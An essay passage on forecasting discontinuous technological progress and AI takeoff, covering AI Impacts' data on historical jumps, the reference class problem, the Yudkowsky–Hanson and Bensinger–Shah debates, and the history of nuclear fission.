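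The missile is an even clearer case, because its jump was almost unavoidable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the first successful one, the Soviet R-7, at about 10,000 knots, though the group was unsure of the exact speed. The missile would have been less than a hundred years ahead of the trend only if it covered ground at under 2,314 knots, and a ballistic missile that slow falls back to earth within 300 kilometres. Any ballistic missile able to cross the ocean at that date would therefore have been more than a century ahead of the trend, so the trends for rockets and planes were enough to predict a jump.

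The size of such a jump can depend a lot on the exact task. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross. For the 140-character message that AI Impacts chose as its measure, the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and there was no working transatlantic telegraph until 1866.

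### New physics

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT needed to do the same job as a unit weight of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, chemists and gunpowder makers raised it from around 0.5 to around 2. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, one of the first nuclear weapons, reached about 4,500. Better chemistry could not have closed the gap, because chemical explosives release the energy of bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release the much greater energy stored in atomic nuclei.

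Grace lists other features that may have contributed. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on developing an explosive. By the time physicists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, so there was no long period of small, early attempts. A chain reaction also requires a threshold amount of material, the critical mass. With so many possible causes and only one case, nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

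The bomb was not a jump on every measure, either. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons produced explosions more cheaply than conventional weapons did, though its evidence on cost was weak.

The superconductor of 1987 also followed a surprise in basic science. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature rose from around 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero within about a year, far beyond the limit physicists had derived from the accepted theory. But new science usually does not produce a jump. Grace estimated from a list of important discoveries that the twentieth century had about 70 advances as fundamental as these two, though probably far fewer immediately gave people a new ability. The eight trends in her data that concerned basic physics were not especially prone to jumps.

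### Measures that few people were trying to improve

Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from about 75 miles away in 1918, firing shells some 25 miles into the air. The shells carried little explosive, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun was accurate enough only to hit something the size of a city. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians, not to destroy Paris. Grace suspects that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. If so, the earlier altitude record reflected the demand for height rather than the limits of technology.

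The Great Eastern was similarly built before most shipowners had a use for such a large ship. Its owners apparently never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables.

AI Impacts separated "features", which are desirable but not a product's main purpose, from measures close to that purpose. A ship's size is a feature, while the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day is close to the purpose of a cotton gin. The 16 trends in product features had 73 of the 88 jumps, about 4.6 each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7 each. The six trends that measured a product's main performance had only two jumps in total, and neither was larger than a hundred years of progress.

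This agrees with Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are working hardest to improve. The evidence is limited, because it covers only six trends and performance is often harder to measure than size, so the researchers may have missed some jumps. Grace left open whether more effort makes jumps rarer.

*Predicting the path of technological innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) provides independent academic evidence from 25 technologies in six markets. It models progress as a series of steps separated by waits. Performance improved in smaller steps when there were more competitors, as Christiano's argument predicts, but the waits between steps were also longer, so more competition does not necessarily mean faster progress. Technologies that had already been through several steps tended to take smaller ones at shorter intervals, which supports Shah's point about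 old fields. The study covered ordinary improvements in commercial products, and the pattern may not hold for leaps as large as the atomic bomb.

### Jumps and changes of rate

Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of the 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The aircraft speed record, for example, had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research plane, put the record 19 years ahead of its trend, and it then rose by 129 miles an hour each year. For superconductors, the yearly rise in the temperature record went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees.

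Grace suggested that fast progress is more likely after a jump, though she had made the observation quickly and thought it needed checking. The group's method may explain part of the link. The group compared each new record with the old rate of progress, and switched to a faster rate only after two jumps in a row. If superconductors had begun to improve by 5.7 degrees a year, a record set one year later would have represented almost 14 years of progress at the old rate. The method would have reported a jump of about 13 years, even though no single discovery was far ahead of the others. The 140-year jump of 1987 is far too large to be explained this way.

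The rarity of jumps does not show that an old trend is safe to extend, because the pace of progress can change without a jump. A jump also does not always begin a lasting period of fast progress. In about a century, the Egyptians raised the record for the tallest structure from the 62.5 metres of the Pyramid of Djoser to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

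## Which earlier cases a new system should be compared with

AI Impacts found far more jumps in product features, such as a ship's size, than in a product's main performance. A forecaster who wants a base rate for a new system has to decide which of these groups it resembles, or whether to compare it with other cases. People have compared AI with electricity, farming, the origin of life and failed prophecies of a new world, and these comparisons lead to very different forecasts.

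### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person or event has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). These two rates support opposite answers about whether a doctor should send John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, to Madeira.

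Both figures can be true because English consumptives are a minority of both Englishmen and consumptives. The doctor needs the figure for English consumptives, which can't be worked out from the other two. If English consumptives make up less than a tenth of each group, Madeira might help or harm them all.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as a frequency, proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For example, to estimate whether a 50-year-old man with diabetes will reach 60, an insurer should use the records of 50-year-old men with diabetes instead of those of all men, if there are enough of them. When a person belongs to two classes whose statistics support opposite predictions, Reichenbach advised gathering statistics on people who belong to both. A doctor can do that, but someone forecasting a new technology may find that the new system is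 the only member of the narrowest class.

In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim (2020) considers how long Kim Jong Un might live. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The lifespans of dictators seem more relevant, especially dictators of small nuclear powers who know that rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up Libya's nuclear programme. But Kim is the only dictator who fits that narrower description, so that group has no earlier cases to compare him with.

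Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every informative interpretation of probability faces this problem, though philosophers have often treated it as one only for those who define probability as a frequency. The classical interpretation divides the possibilities into equal cases, and the answers change with the division, as they did for Keynes's unseen book. On the logical interpretation, a probability is how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion, so someone has to choose the evidence. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and that tendency depends on which features count as part of the set-up.

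Others treat probability as a personal degree of belief and require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. This avoids the problem, but Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why anyone should rely on the resulting numbers.

Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. Smith then has one probability of recovering given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, and neither is his real probability. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell the doctor which probability to act on.

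Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone predicting many individual cases at once, though not for a single case. An insurer can check its forecasts for smokers, for pensioners and for pensioners who smoke, and correct them wherever they are wrong. Forecasts about the first AGI can't be corrected this way, because there will be only one case to check.

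### When a fact makes the wider class irrelevant

In the 2021 exchanges, Rob Bensinger compared relying on the general record of technology to a bookshop customer worrying that the shop may not have the book she wants because most shops don't sell books. She already knows that this one does, so the share of all shops that sell books is irrelevant. Bensinger thought that people who know they are doing something like "inventing a new human" should likewise stop asking how often technologies in general have let anyone take over the world.

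Philosophers call this relationship screening off. A fact F screens off a reference class C from an outcome J if

P(J | F and C) = P(J | F)

Then, once someone knows F, learning that the case also belongs to C doesn't change the probability of J. For example, if F is "this is a bookshop" and J is "this shop sells books", the probability of J given F is 1, with or without the information about C.

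A fact about a particular case can make the record of its wider class irrelevant without settling the outcome. Suppose a gambler knows that a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time. He can't be sure how the next toss will land, but the record of ordinary coins won't help him predict it, because he already knows this coin's own rate.

Bensinger's customer is in a different position, because she wants a particular book. Suppose it is an atlas stocked by half of high-street bookshops but only a tenth of those in railway stations. Even once she knows she is in a bookshop, its location still affects the chance that it has the atlas. She no longer needs the base rate for all shops, but she does need the rate for bookshops in that kind of location. She can easily find it, because there are many bookshops. But the only previous case of something like inventing a new human is the evolution of humans,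 and a single case hardly provides a rate.

She must also be sure that the shop sells books. If she is only 90% sure, what other shops sell should still have some effect on her estimate. Rohin Shah's disagreement with Bensinger was partly about whether a similar fact was true. He agreed that reference classes become harder to use for a device based on entirely new physics, but he did not think AGI would involve anything comparable.

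A fact may make a class of earlier cases irrelevant to one question but not to another. Once physicists can calculate a bomb's explosive power, the history of shipbuilding adds nothing to that estimate. It may still help them estimate how long the project will take or how far it will exceed its budget, because shipbuilders and bomb makers both plan large projects.

### Combining close and distant cases

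Most facts about a new technology place it in a narrower class without revealing how often members of that class jump. The forecaster may know of two or three close cases, and the wider class still helps her to interpret them. One standard formula for combining the two is

estimate = (c × m + s) / (c + n)

Here m is the rate of jumps in the broad class, and s is the number of jumps among n closer cases. The number c is how many close cases she treats the broad rate as being worth. Setting m to 1/2 in this formula gives Carnap's rules for learning from a run of cases.

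Suppose 5% of technologies in the broad class jumped, and both of two close cases did. If the broad rate counts as much as 20 close cases, the estimate is (1 + 2)/22, or about 14%. If it counts as much as two, the estimate is (0.1 + 2)/4, or about 53%.

| Strength of the broad rate, c | No jumps in 2 close cases | 2 jumps in 2 close cases | 20 jumps in 20 close cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 53% | 91% |
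| 20 | 4.5% | 14% | 53% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 14% |

With only two close cases, the answer depends mostly on c. It reflects how alike the forecaster thinks different kinds of technology are. In the statistical model behind the formula, the rates of jumps in the various narrow classes have a standard deviation of

√[m(1 − m) / (c + 1)]

With m at 5%, this is about 5 percentage points when c is 20 and about 13 when c is 2. Almost no kind of technology jumps more than half the time when c is 20, but about 2% of kinds do when c is 2. In that case, two jumps in a row are a good reason to suspect that the new system belongs to one of those kinds.

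Researchers could therefore estimate c by sorting past technologies into many kinds and measuring how much their rates of jumps differ. The existing counts cover 38 trends and 50 technologies, which are too few to divide into many kinds. Until there are larger counts, two forecasters who accept the same formula, broad rate and close cases can still choose different values of c and give answers as far apart as 14% and 53%.

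The formula also assumes that the forecaster picks the close cases without regard to whether they jumped. Suppose she chose the origin of life and the evolution of humans because they changed the world so much. Two jumps out of two is then a result of how she chose, and is weak evidence of how often such cases jump. She could add eight groups of clever animals that had no such effect, such as crows and dolphins, though she would have to justify counting them as close cases. With two jumps in ten, the estimate falls from 14% to 10% when c is 20, and from 53% to 18% when c is 2.

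### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky believes that people often choose a reference class because it supports what they already think. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, a 2010 post, he called the resulting disputes "reference class tennis" and gave three possible classes for self-improving AI.

| Reference class | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world, good or evil, is coming | Nothing of the kind will happen, since such beliefs have allegedly never come true |
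| The start of faster growth with animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The economy will begin to double every week or two |
| The origin of life, and the change from evolution to human design | Things will not go on roughly as before |

A fellow contributor to the site had proposed beliefs in a new world as the reference class, while Hanson proposed earlier changes in growth. Hanson estimates that animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson's forecast shows that reference-class reasoning can predict extremely abrupt change, so preferring it is not the same as holding a default prior of continuity.

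Yudkowsky himself compared AI with the origin of life, to show how easy it is to find a class of earlier cases that supports a forecast. He noted that whichever forecast came true, people could say afterwards that AI had been like the cases used to support it and unlike the others. He preferred to make weak, vague predictions by reasoning about causes.

In the comments, Hanson thought that the obvious outside view of contact with aliens was the record of earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't instead extrapolate the trend for contacts to become more peaceful as technology advances, which would suggest very peaceful aliens. Each needed a theory of what makes contact peaceful to justify his choice of historical evidence.

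According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Outside view as the main debiasing technique*, people need a model of a thing before they can place it in a class. Manheim agrees, and his example of Tesla's share price shows how a model can help. In August 2020 the price was $1,800, but for 90% of the previous year it had been between $200 and $1,000. That range was clearly a poor guide to the next six months. Other companies whose shares had risen ninefold in a year were also a poor guide, because they were few and had little in common with Tesla.

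Forecasters with a standard model of share prices, in which each day's change is largely random, need to know how much the price usually moves. They can estimate this from records of Tesla and similar companies, without finding earlier prices like today's. Manheim says that the exact choice of reference class then matters much less. Measuring a jump by how many years of past progress it equals, as AI Impacts does, serves a similar purpose, but it depends on a year of progress in ships being comparable to a year of progress in computing.

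For harder cases, Manheim recommends consulting several reference classes. This makes it harder to get a desired answer by choosing a particular class, but the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each one. A commenter pointed out that there is no limit to the number of possible classes, and that the few that come to mind are a biased sample.

### How similar the earlier cases must be

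Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing about which earlier cases to use for comparison since Hanson's 2005 message on forecasting innovation. Yudkowsky replied that an outside view requires cases that are almost independent draws from a single distribution, and a class so obvious that nobody has to invent it. Kahneman's curriculum team had such a class, but Yudkowsky thought there was none for the arrival of AI.

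Hanson proposed collecting past predictions of events that the forecaster had described as unlike anything before, and counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find, and asked why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. No list of predictions of unprecedented events existed, so the researcher would have to decide what to include and would probably remember the cases that suited his thesis.

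Hanson answered that detailed reasoning about a case is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. He compared the outside view to simple linear models, which often predict better than experts even though the world isn't linear. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people normally treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones.

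Hanson's count would be useful, and fixed rules for what to include would answer part of Yudkowsky's objection. The count would show how far to trust people who say that something is unprecedented, but it would not distinguish between two such people with very different reasons.

Yudkowsky set out the limits of the outside view more fully in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), an imaginary dialogue. A character called Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep, and he dismisses any appeal to differences between the two cases as special pleading. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight itself. Plato finds it self-evident that life is a cyclical process, but neither speaker can test which resemblance matters.

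The opponent recommends using past cases for tasks that people have done many times under similar conditions and whose difficulties they tend to underestimate. He recommends mechanistic reasoning for new things whose parts engineers all understand. For example, engineers designed a spacecraft that could land on the Moon without any earlier landings to count, even though very few arrangements of metal and fuel would work. He accepts that neither method may work for things that are poorly understood and unlike anything else. But people with rival models can at least argue about what happens inside such a thing, and events may show who was right.

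Plato makes the strong reply that we trust engineers because their detailed calculations have succeeded so often. On this view, a forecaster needs a reference class even to decide when to set reference classes aside. The dispute is then whether a theory of AI is more like an engineer's calculation or a philosopher's speculation.

In the 2010 post, Yudkowsky uses homework to explain what a suitable class looks like. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they had with similar work in the past. Each essay is as similar to the next as it is to the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky compares to drawing balls from the same barrel. Laplace's rule requires this exchangeability. He argues that such experiments are no evidence that projecting from four changes in growth, spread over 600 million years, is better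 than thinking about how AI would work.

Yudkowsky is right that success with homework doesn't carry over to every use of history. But his own standard would rule out more than Hanson's projection. The Great Eastern and the atomic bomb weren't alike in the way he requires either, so by his standard we could learn little about any new technology from AI Impacts' counts. Hanson places outside and inside views on a continuum. Outside views rely on surface features of known value, while inside views rely on longer chains of inference about internal features. He wanted to know how well earlier forecasters had done with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". He also denied trying to end the discussion with his projection, since he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments.

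In a 2021 Center on Long-Term Risk post that lists the many meanings of "outside view", Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the term. He suggested they say instead whether they are using a reference class, extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts or drawing an analogy, which he describes as a reference class with lower standards. He had heard someone argue that AGI requires the outside view because nobody has ever seen it take off. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if people had seen many such takeoffs.

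A later reviewer of the post objected that a word can be useful even if people often misuse it, and said the distinction had improved their own forecasts. Another reader kept both terms because they mark a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his stronger version. Either way, citing only that "electricity took decades to spread" is an analogy, and it becomes reference-class reasoning only when someone adds the other technologies and counts how many also took decades.

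### AI as electricity or as a new species

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and opposed the tendency to treat it as "akin to a separate species". In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) writes that the fundamental question is whether AI is normal.

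Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies by looking at how inventions come to affect society. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, and many of the delays have nothing to do with the quality of the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such limits to hold even if AI can improve itself, but acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong in that case.

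This is the kind of reason Norton asked for, a fact that explains the earlier cases and may also apply to the new one. It supports the conclusion that AI's effects will be gradual, but not that its abilities will improve gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction, and add that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view. The comparison with electricity therefore gives little reason to expect AI's abilities to stay close to their earlier trend.

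*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption, but argues that this describes the institutions adopting AI rather than AI itself. It puts AI in a new category because earlier tools complemented human thinking, while AI emulates it and can act on the world by itself. In his 2021 post, Kokotajlo used the choice between treating AI as a technology and treating it as a new intelligent species as an example of what he meant by an analogy. Scott Alexander argued in his 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human abilities to the highest possible level, so machines might go well beyond them.

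Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools, including AI, and that biology does not set its limits. The 2026 critique objects that if every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people using it, then by definition AI can't overtake people. The objection is fair where people contribute little, as in chess, where a human partner no longer helps the strongest programs.

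The claim that AI is the first technology to emulate thinking is too broad. "Computer" was once a job, and machines took over that mental work without taking over anything else. To set AI apart, critics have to point to something calculating machines lacked, such as the ability to do nearly all kinds of mental work or to act without an operator. Few earlier technologies share those features, which leaves very few cases to compare AI with.

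Most new species have changed the world very little, so the large class of new species doesn't support the critics as it stands. The critics have in mind a species more capable than all existing ones, and humans are the only clear example. With a broad rate of 5%, one jump in one close case gives an estimate of 10% if c is 20 and 37% if c is 2. The human example therefore matters much more to someone who thinks that minds have little in common with other technologies than to someone who thinks they are similar.

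The two sides also disagree about what to compare AI's adoption with. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and that a computer had cost far more to try. The 2026 critique proposes comparing AI with social media, search engines and smartphones instead. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a popular chart that compares ChatGPT's early growth with that of Facebook and Netflix, because a social network is of little use until other people join, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee.

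These are good arguments about a reference class. Price, hours of use and the need for other users all affect how fast a product spreads, and researchers can measure all three and could adjust for them together. So far, each side has mainly used them to dismiss the other's comparisons.

Some sceptics reply that "this one is different" can be used to dismiss any evidence. A believer can dismiss historical evidence about the limits of new technologies by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would overcome them, and evidence about present AI by saying that the system in question doesn't exist yet. Promoters of the dot-com boom also said that the old rules no longer applied. The sceptics add that historians still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output, so nobody should expect to predict the effects of an unprecedented system by reasoning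 alone.

That last argument also applies to confident forecasts of slow change, which depend on knowing why earlier technologies spread as they did. The rest is a good objection to anyone who appeals to intelligence without saying what it would do, but a weaker one to anyone who describes a specific mechanism. One defender of conceptual reasoning gave the example of whether AI will automate all human mental work. Television and electricity did not, but there was never a clear way they could have, whereas there is one for AI.

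The 2026 critique argues that the other side's reasoning also proves too much. If the failure of past predictions of a break were enough to show that the next one will fail, no change could ever be greater than all earlier ones. But a base rate doesn't have to imply this, since even a low chance of such a change each time makes one likely eventually.

The adoption of electricity may be the best guide to how quickly law firms will reorganise around AI, but a poor guide to whether people will stay in control of it. Even for law firms, the comparison holds only if people do the reorganising. Factory owners took decades to rebuild their plants around electric motors, partly because they had to work out new layouts themselves. An AI that could plan and carry out such changes would shorten the delay for law firms, but a legislature could still take as long as before to change the law.

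## How far a detail about the new system should move the estimate

A reference class gives a forecaster a starting point, but she also learns facts about the new system. In 2021 Rob Bensinger and Rohin Shah argued about how much those facts should change her estimate, using an imaginary bomb as their example.

### A warning in 1800

In Bensinger's story, an alien tells someone in 1800 that totally new physics will let people build a bomb that destroys a city. Bensinger first used the story to ask who would build the bomb, and saw no reason to rule out a lone scientist in a basement. If the physics had been easy enough, he said, someone might have built the bomb the way Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, in secret over seven years. He thought the scenario was strange mostly because such a bomb was possible at all.

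Bensinger then asked whether the first such bomb might ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. Some people give a very low probability to a sudden, vastly superhuman AI because nothing with so large an effect has happened before. He argued that the same reasoning would have made someone in 1800 nearly certain that the Earth would survive the bomb. He thought this was plainly wrong, because the bomb doesn't work like gunpowder. Its power is a question of physics, and the sizes of earlier boats and buildings are "a negligible input". He allowed that someone in 1800 might have found a reason to suspect that the Earth would survive, but not to be confident of it.

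Shah argued that if one technology in 20 had a sudden, very large effect, someone in 1800 who knew nothing else should give the destruction of the Earth a probability of about 5%. He said that "entirely new physics" is an important detail and should move the estimate away from 5%. He agreed that this detail makes earlier cases harder to use, but he would not discard them, because some unknown regularity might hold for new physics too.

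Bensinger replied that when explosives first become able to destroy a city, people should estimate the effect from what they know of physics and spend little or no time on comparisons with the first steam engine or telescope. Shah answered that nobody would expect anything special when ordinary bombs first became big enough to demolish a football stadium. In his view, a new mechanism is a reason to expect something unusual, but reaching a size that people find significant is not.

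Bensinger based his view of AI on humans, who can do particle physics although nothing in their ancestors' lives required it. He said the view didn't depend on mysterious new physics. He suggested that a closer analogy for AI would be an alien who said the bomb would use processes like those in the Sun.

Bensinger conceded that AI might be unlike the bomb, since people might already know from observation that current AI systems are basically scaled-down humans. But he said that if the two cases are alike, the history of technology is not very useful. Shah agreed with this second point, but thought the dispute was mostly about whether AGI involves anything comparable to totally new physics, and guessed that it does not.

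Neither of them discussed how much larger the second disaster is than the first. The Earth's surface is about 50 million times larger than the area affected by a bomb that flattens ten square kilometres. A bomb that burns only its own fuel will not affect the whole surface by accident, but one that starts a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea might. The listener in 1800 therefore needed to know whether ordinary matter can sustain such a reaction, which they couldn't learn by counting past jumps.

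One reader of the exchange thought that people could have answered the question even then, because meteors strike the Earth and volcanoes erupt without setting the planet alight. Another replied that a universe in which every nuclear weapon ignites its surroundings would have looked the same in 1800. The argument from meteors and volcanoes covers only conditions that nature has already produced on Earth, and the listener could not tell whether the bomb would go beyond them.

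### What makes a detail strong

A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. A detail with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. A ratio of 19 would raise the probability to 50%, and a ratio of 171 would raise it to 90%. The table also shows two other starting points, both rough estimates from AI Impacts' counts. One is a 1% chance of a large jump in a given decade, and the other is a 14% chance that a given level of performance is passed during a large jump.

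| Starting probability | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 19 | Ratio of 171 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 16% | 63% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 50% | 90% |
| 14% | 25% | 62% | 76% | 97% |

For a detail D, the ratio is at most 1 / P(D | no jump), because P(D | jump) can't exceed 1. For the ratio to reach 171, D must occur in at most one in 171 of the technologies that did not jump, even if every technology that jumped had it. A detail that is common among technologies that jumped is therefore weak evidence unless it is rare among those that did not.

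Shah imagined a claim that Alice, a stranger in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home, and gave it a probability below 10%. Learning that she loves Halloween would raise this probability modestly, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year would raise it a lot.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has a hidden skeleton, and we then learn that they love Halloween. If 80% of people with hidden skeletons love Halloween and 30% of everyone else does, the ratio of those two rates is 2.7, and the probability rises to 23%. Suppose we instead learn that they run a haunted house. If 20% of people with hidden skeletons run one and only 0.2% of everyone else does, the ratio is 100, and the probability rises to 92%. Running a haunted house is stronger evidence, even though most skeleton owners don't do it, because it is so rare among everyone else.

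The existing counts of technologies are too small to establish a very high likelihood ratio. Sempere's list of 50 technologies includes 38 without a big jump. If none of those 38 had a given detail, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 7.6% of technologies without a big jump have it. That supports a ratio of at most about 13, which would raise a 5% estimate to 41%. A ratio of 100 or more would have to come from a theory of how the technology works.

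A forecaster can multiply the ratios of several details only if each adds something new. Four such details with a ratio of 4 each would combine to 256 and raise an estimate of 5% to 93%. But if three of them follow from the fourth, the combined ratio is still 4, and the estimate rises only to 17%. In the case of the atomic bomb, the new physics, the chain reaction and the critical mass all came from the way uranium nuclei split, so they were not independent evidence.

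### Which details are diagnostic

Reliance on new physics is fairly good evidence that a technology will bring a large jump, but weaker evidence than the bomb alone would suggest. Two of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large, robust jumps, nuclear weapons and the superconductor of 1987, followed surprises in basic physics. If 2% of technologies without such jumps rest on new physics, then new physics is 10 times as common among the events with jumps (20% / 2%). If 5% do, it is only 4 times as common. Nobody has counted how many do, but Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 equally fundamental advances, few of which immediately gave people a new ability, so a very high ratio is unlikely.

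Thresholds are common among jumps, including the four Atlantic crossings and the bomb, but they are also common where there is no jump. A bridge is useless until it reaches the other bank, and most products have some minimum below which nobody wants them. The existence of a threshold therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It becomes strong evidence for a jump when someone can also measure how fast the technology is improving below the threshold, as observers of rockets could in the 1950s.

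A feedback loop is similar, because people have long used machine tools to make better machine tools, and computers to design better computers. What matters is the strength of the loop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, discusses an economic model of software progress:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra effort helps more. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

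dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next more than the growing difficulty slows it, and A becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. If λ is smaller than β, the percentage growth rate falls over time. The paper reports estimates by Erdil and colleagues that put λ/β at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for several other fields were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. Given these estimates, λ/β for the loop could be above or below 1.

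The DeepMind paper also argues that a strong loop would speed up progress over time without causing a jump relative to research effort. Suppose AI systems doing research multiply total effort by a hundred, and progress is proportional to effort. A single year then brings a hundred years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts would record this as a jump of 99 years, but a graph of progress against effort would show no jump. This is reassuring only if preparation for the new systems speeds up as well, which, according to the paper, will probably require help from AI.

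People have used large budgets as evidence for both sudden jumps and smooth progress. The bomb's enormous cost may help explain its jump, but the DeepMind paper treats heavy spending on AI as a reason to expect smooth progress, partly because, as Carl Shulman argued, many separate contributions average out. A budget can also come too late to be a useful clue. The American military provided $6,000 for uranium research in early 1940, but the whole project eventually cost $2 billion.

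"Works like the brain" is the hardest detail to assess because it has two meanings. It may mean that a system consists of many simple connected units. That has been true of neural networks since the 1950s, including during decades of slow progress, so it is weak evidence for a jump. Or it may mean that the system can learn to do almost anything a person can. That would be far more informative, but it is close to what the forecaster is trying to predict.

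Shah noted that the wording of a question can also introduce evidence unnoticed. Nobody would bother to say that a bomb uses processes like those in the Sun if it were just a bigger fire, so the listener infers that it must be something new. He thought "processes like those in the human brain" had the same effect on people thinking about AI. In his skeleton example, a random sentence generator produces the claim, so the listener can't treat someone's decision to make it as evidence. In real life, a forecaster has to ask how often people make the same claim about systems that turn out to be ordinary, as companies selling AI have done many times.

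The strength of a detail also depends on what else the listener knows. In 1800 people could suppose that the Sun was a very large fire. By 1870 physicists could calculate that a Sun made of coal would burn out in about 5,000 years. They thought it shone because it was slowly shrinking under its own gravity, but a Sun powered that way would not have lasted as long as geologists needed to explain the Earth's rocks. A geologist of 1870 who heard the alien's message would have had good reason to consider an unknown source of energy.

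### What physicists and the public knew about fission

It took physicists about forty years to learn whether an atomic bomb was possible. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) trace what scientists and the press said about it at each stage. By 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy was calling the Earth a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator. He later estimated that radioactive elements release nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had ever obtained from the same weight of matter. His estimate gave a good idea of how powerful an atomic bomb would be, but not of whether anyone could build one.

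Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, joked in 1903 that the right detonator might turn the whole Earth into helium. Around 1919 he told a friend not to worry, because if this were possible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Like the argument from meteors, his argument covers what nature does unaided but not what people might assemble in a laboratory.

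In September 1933 Rutherford dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine", given the means and knowledge then available. His reason was sound. Physicists could split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, but by his later figures only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts and each split released 17 million, the experiment used about six million times as much energy as it produced. A newspaper reader would have found several distinguished scientists agreeing with him and a few holding out hope.

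The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that, as he crossed Southampton Row, he realized that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no electric charge, so Rutherford's objection about wasted protons would not apply.

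Szilard now had a mechanism, but he did not know of any element that would make it work. His first candidate, beryllium, seemed heavy enough to break apart only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The physicists he approached were unenthusiastic. In the last days of 1938, after indium had also failed, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

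That same month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electron volts. The most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts. Szilard cabled London to disregard his letter.

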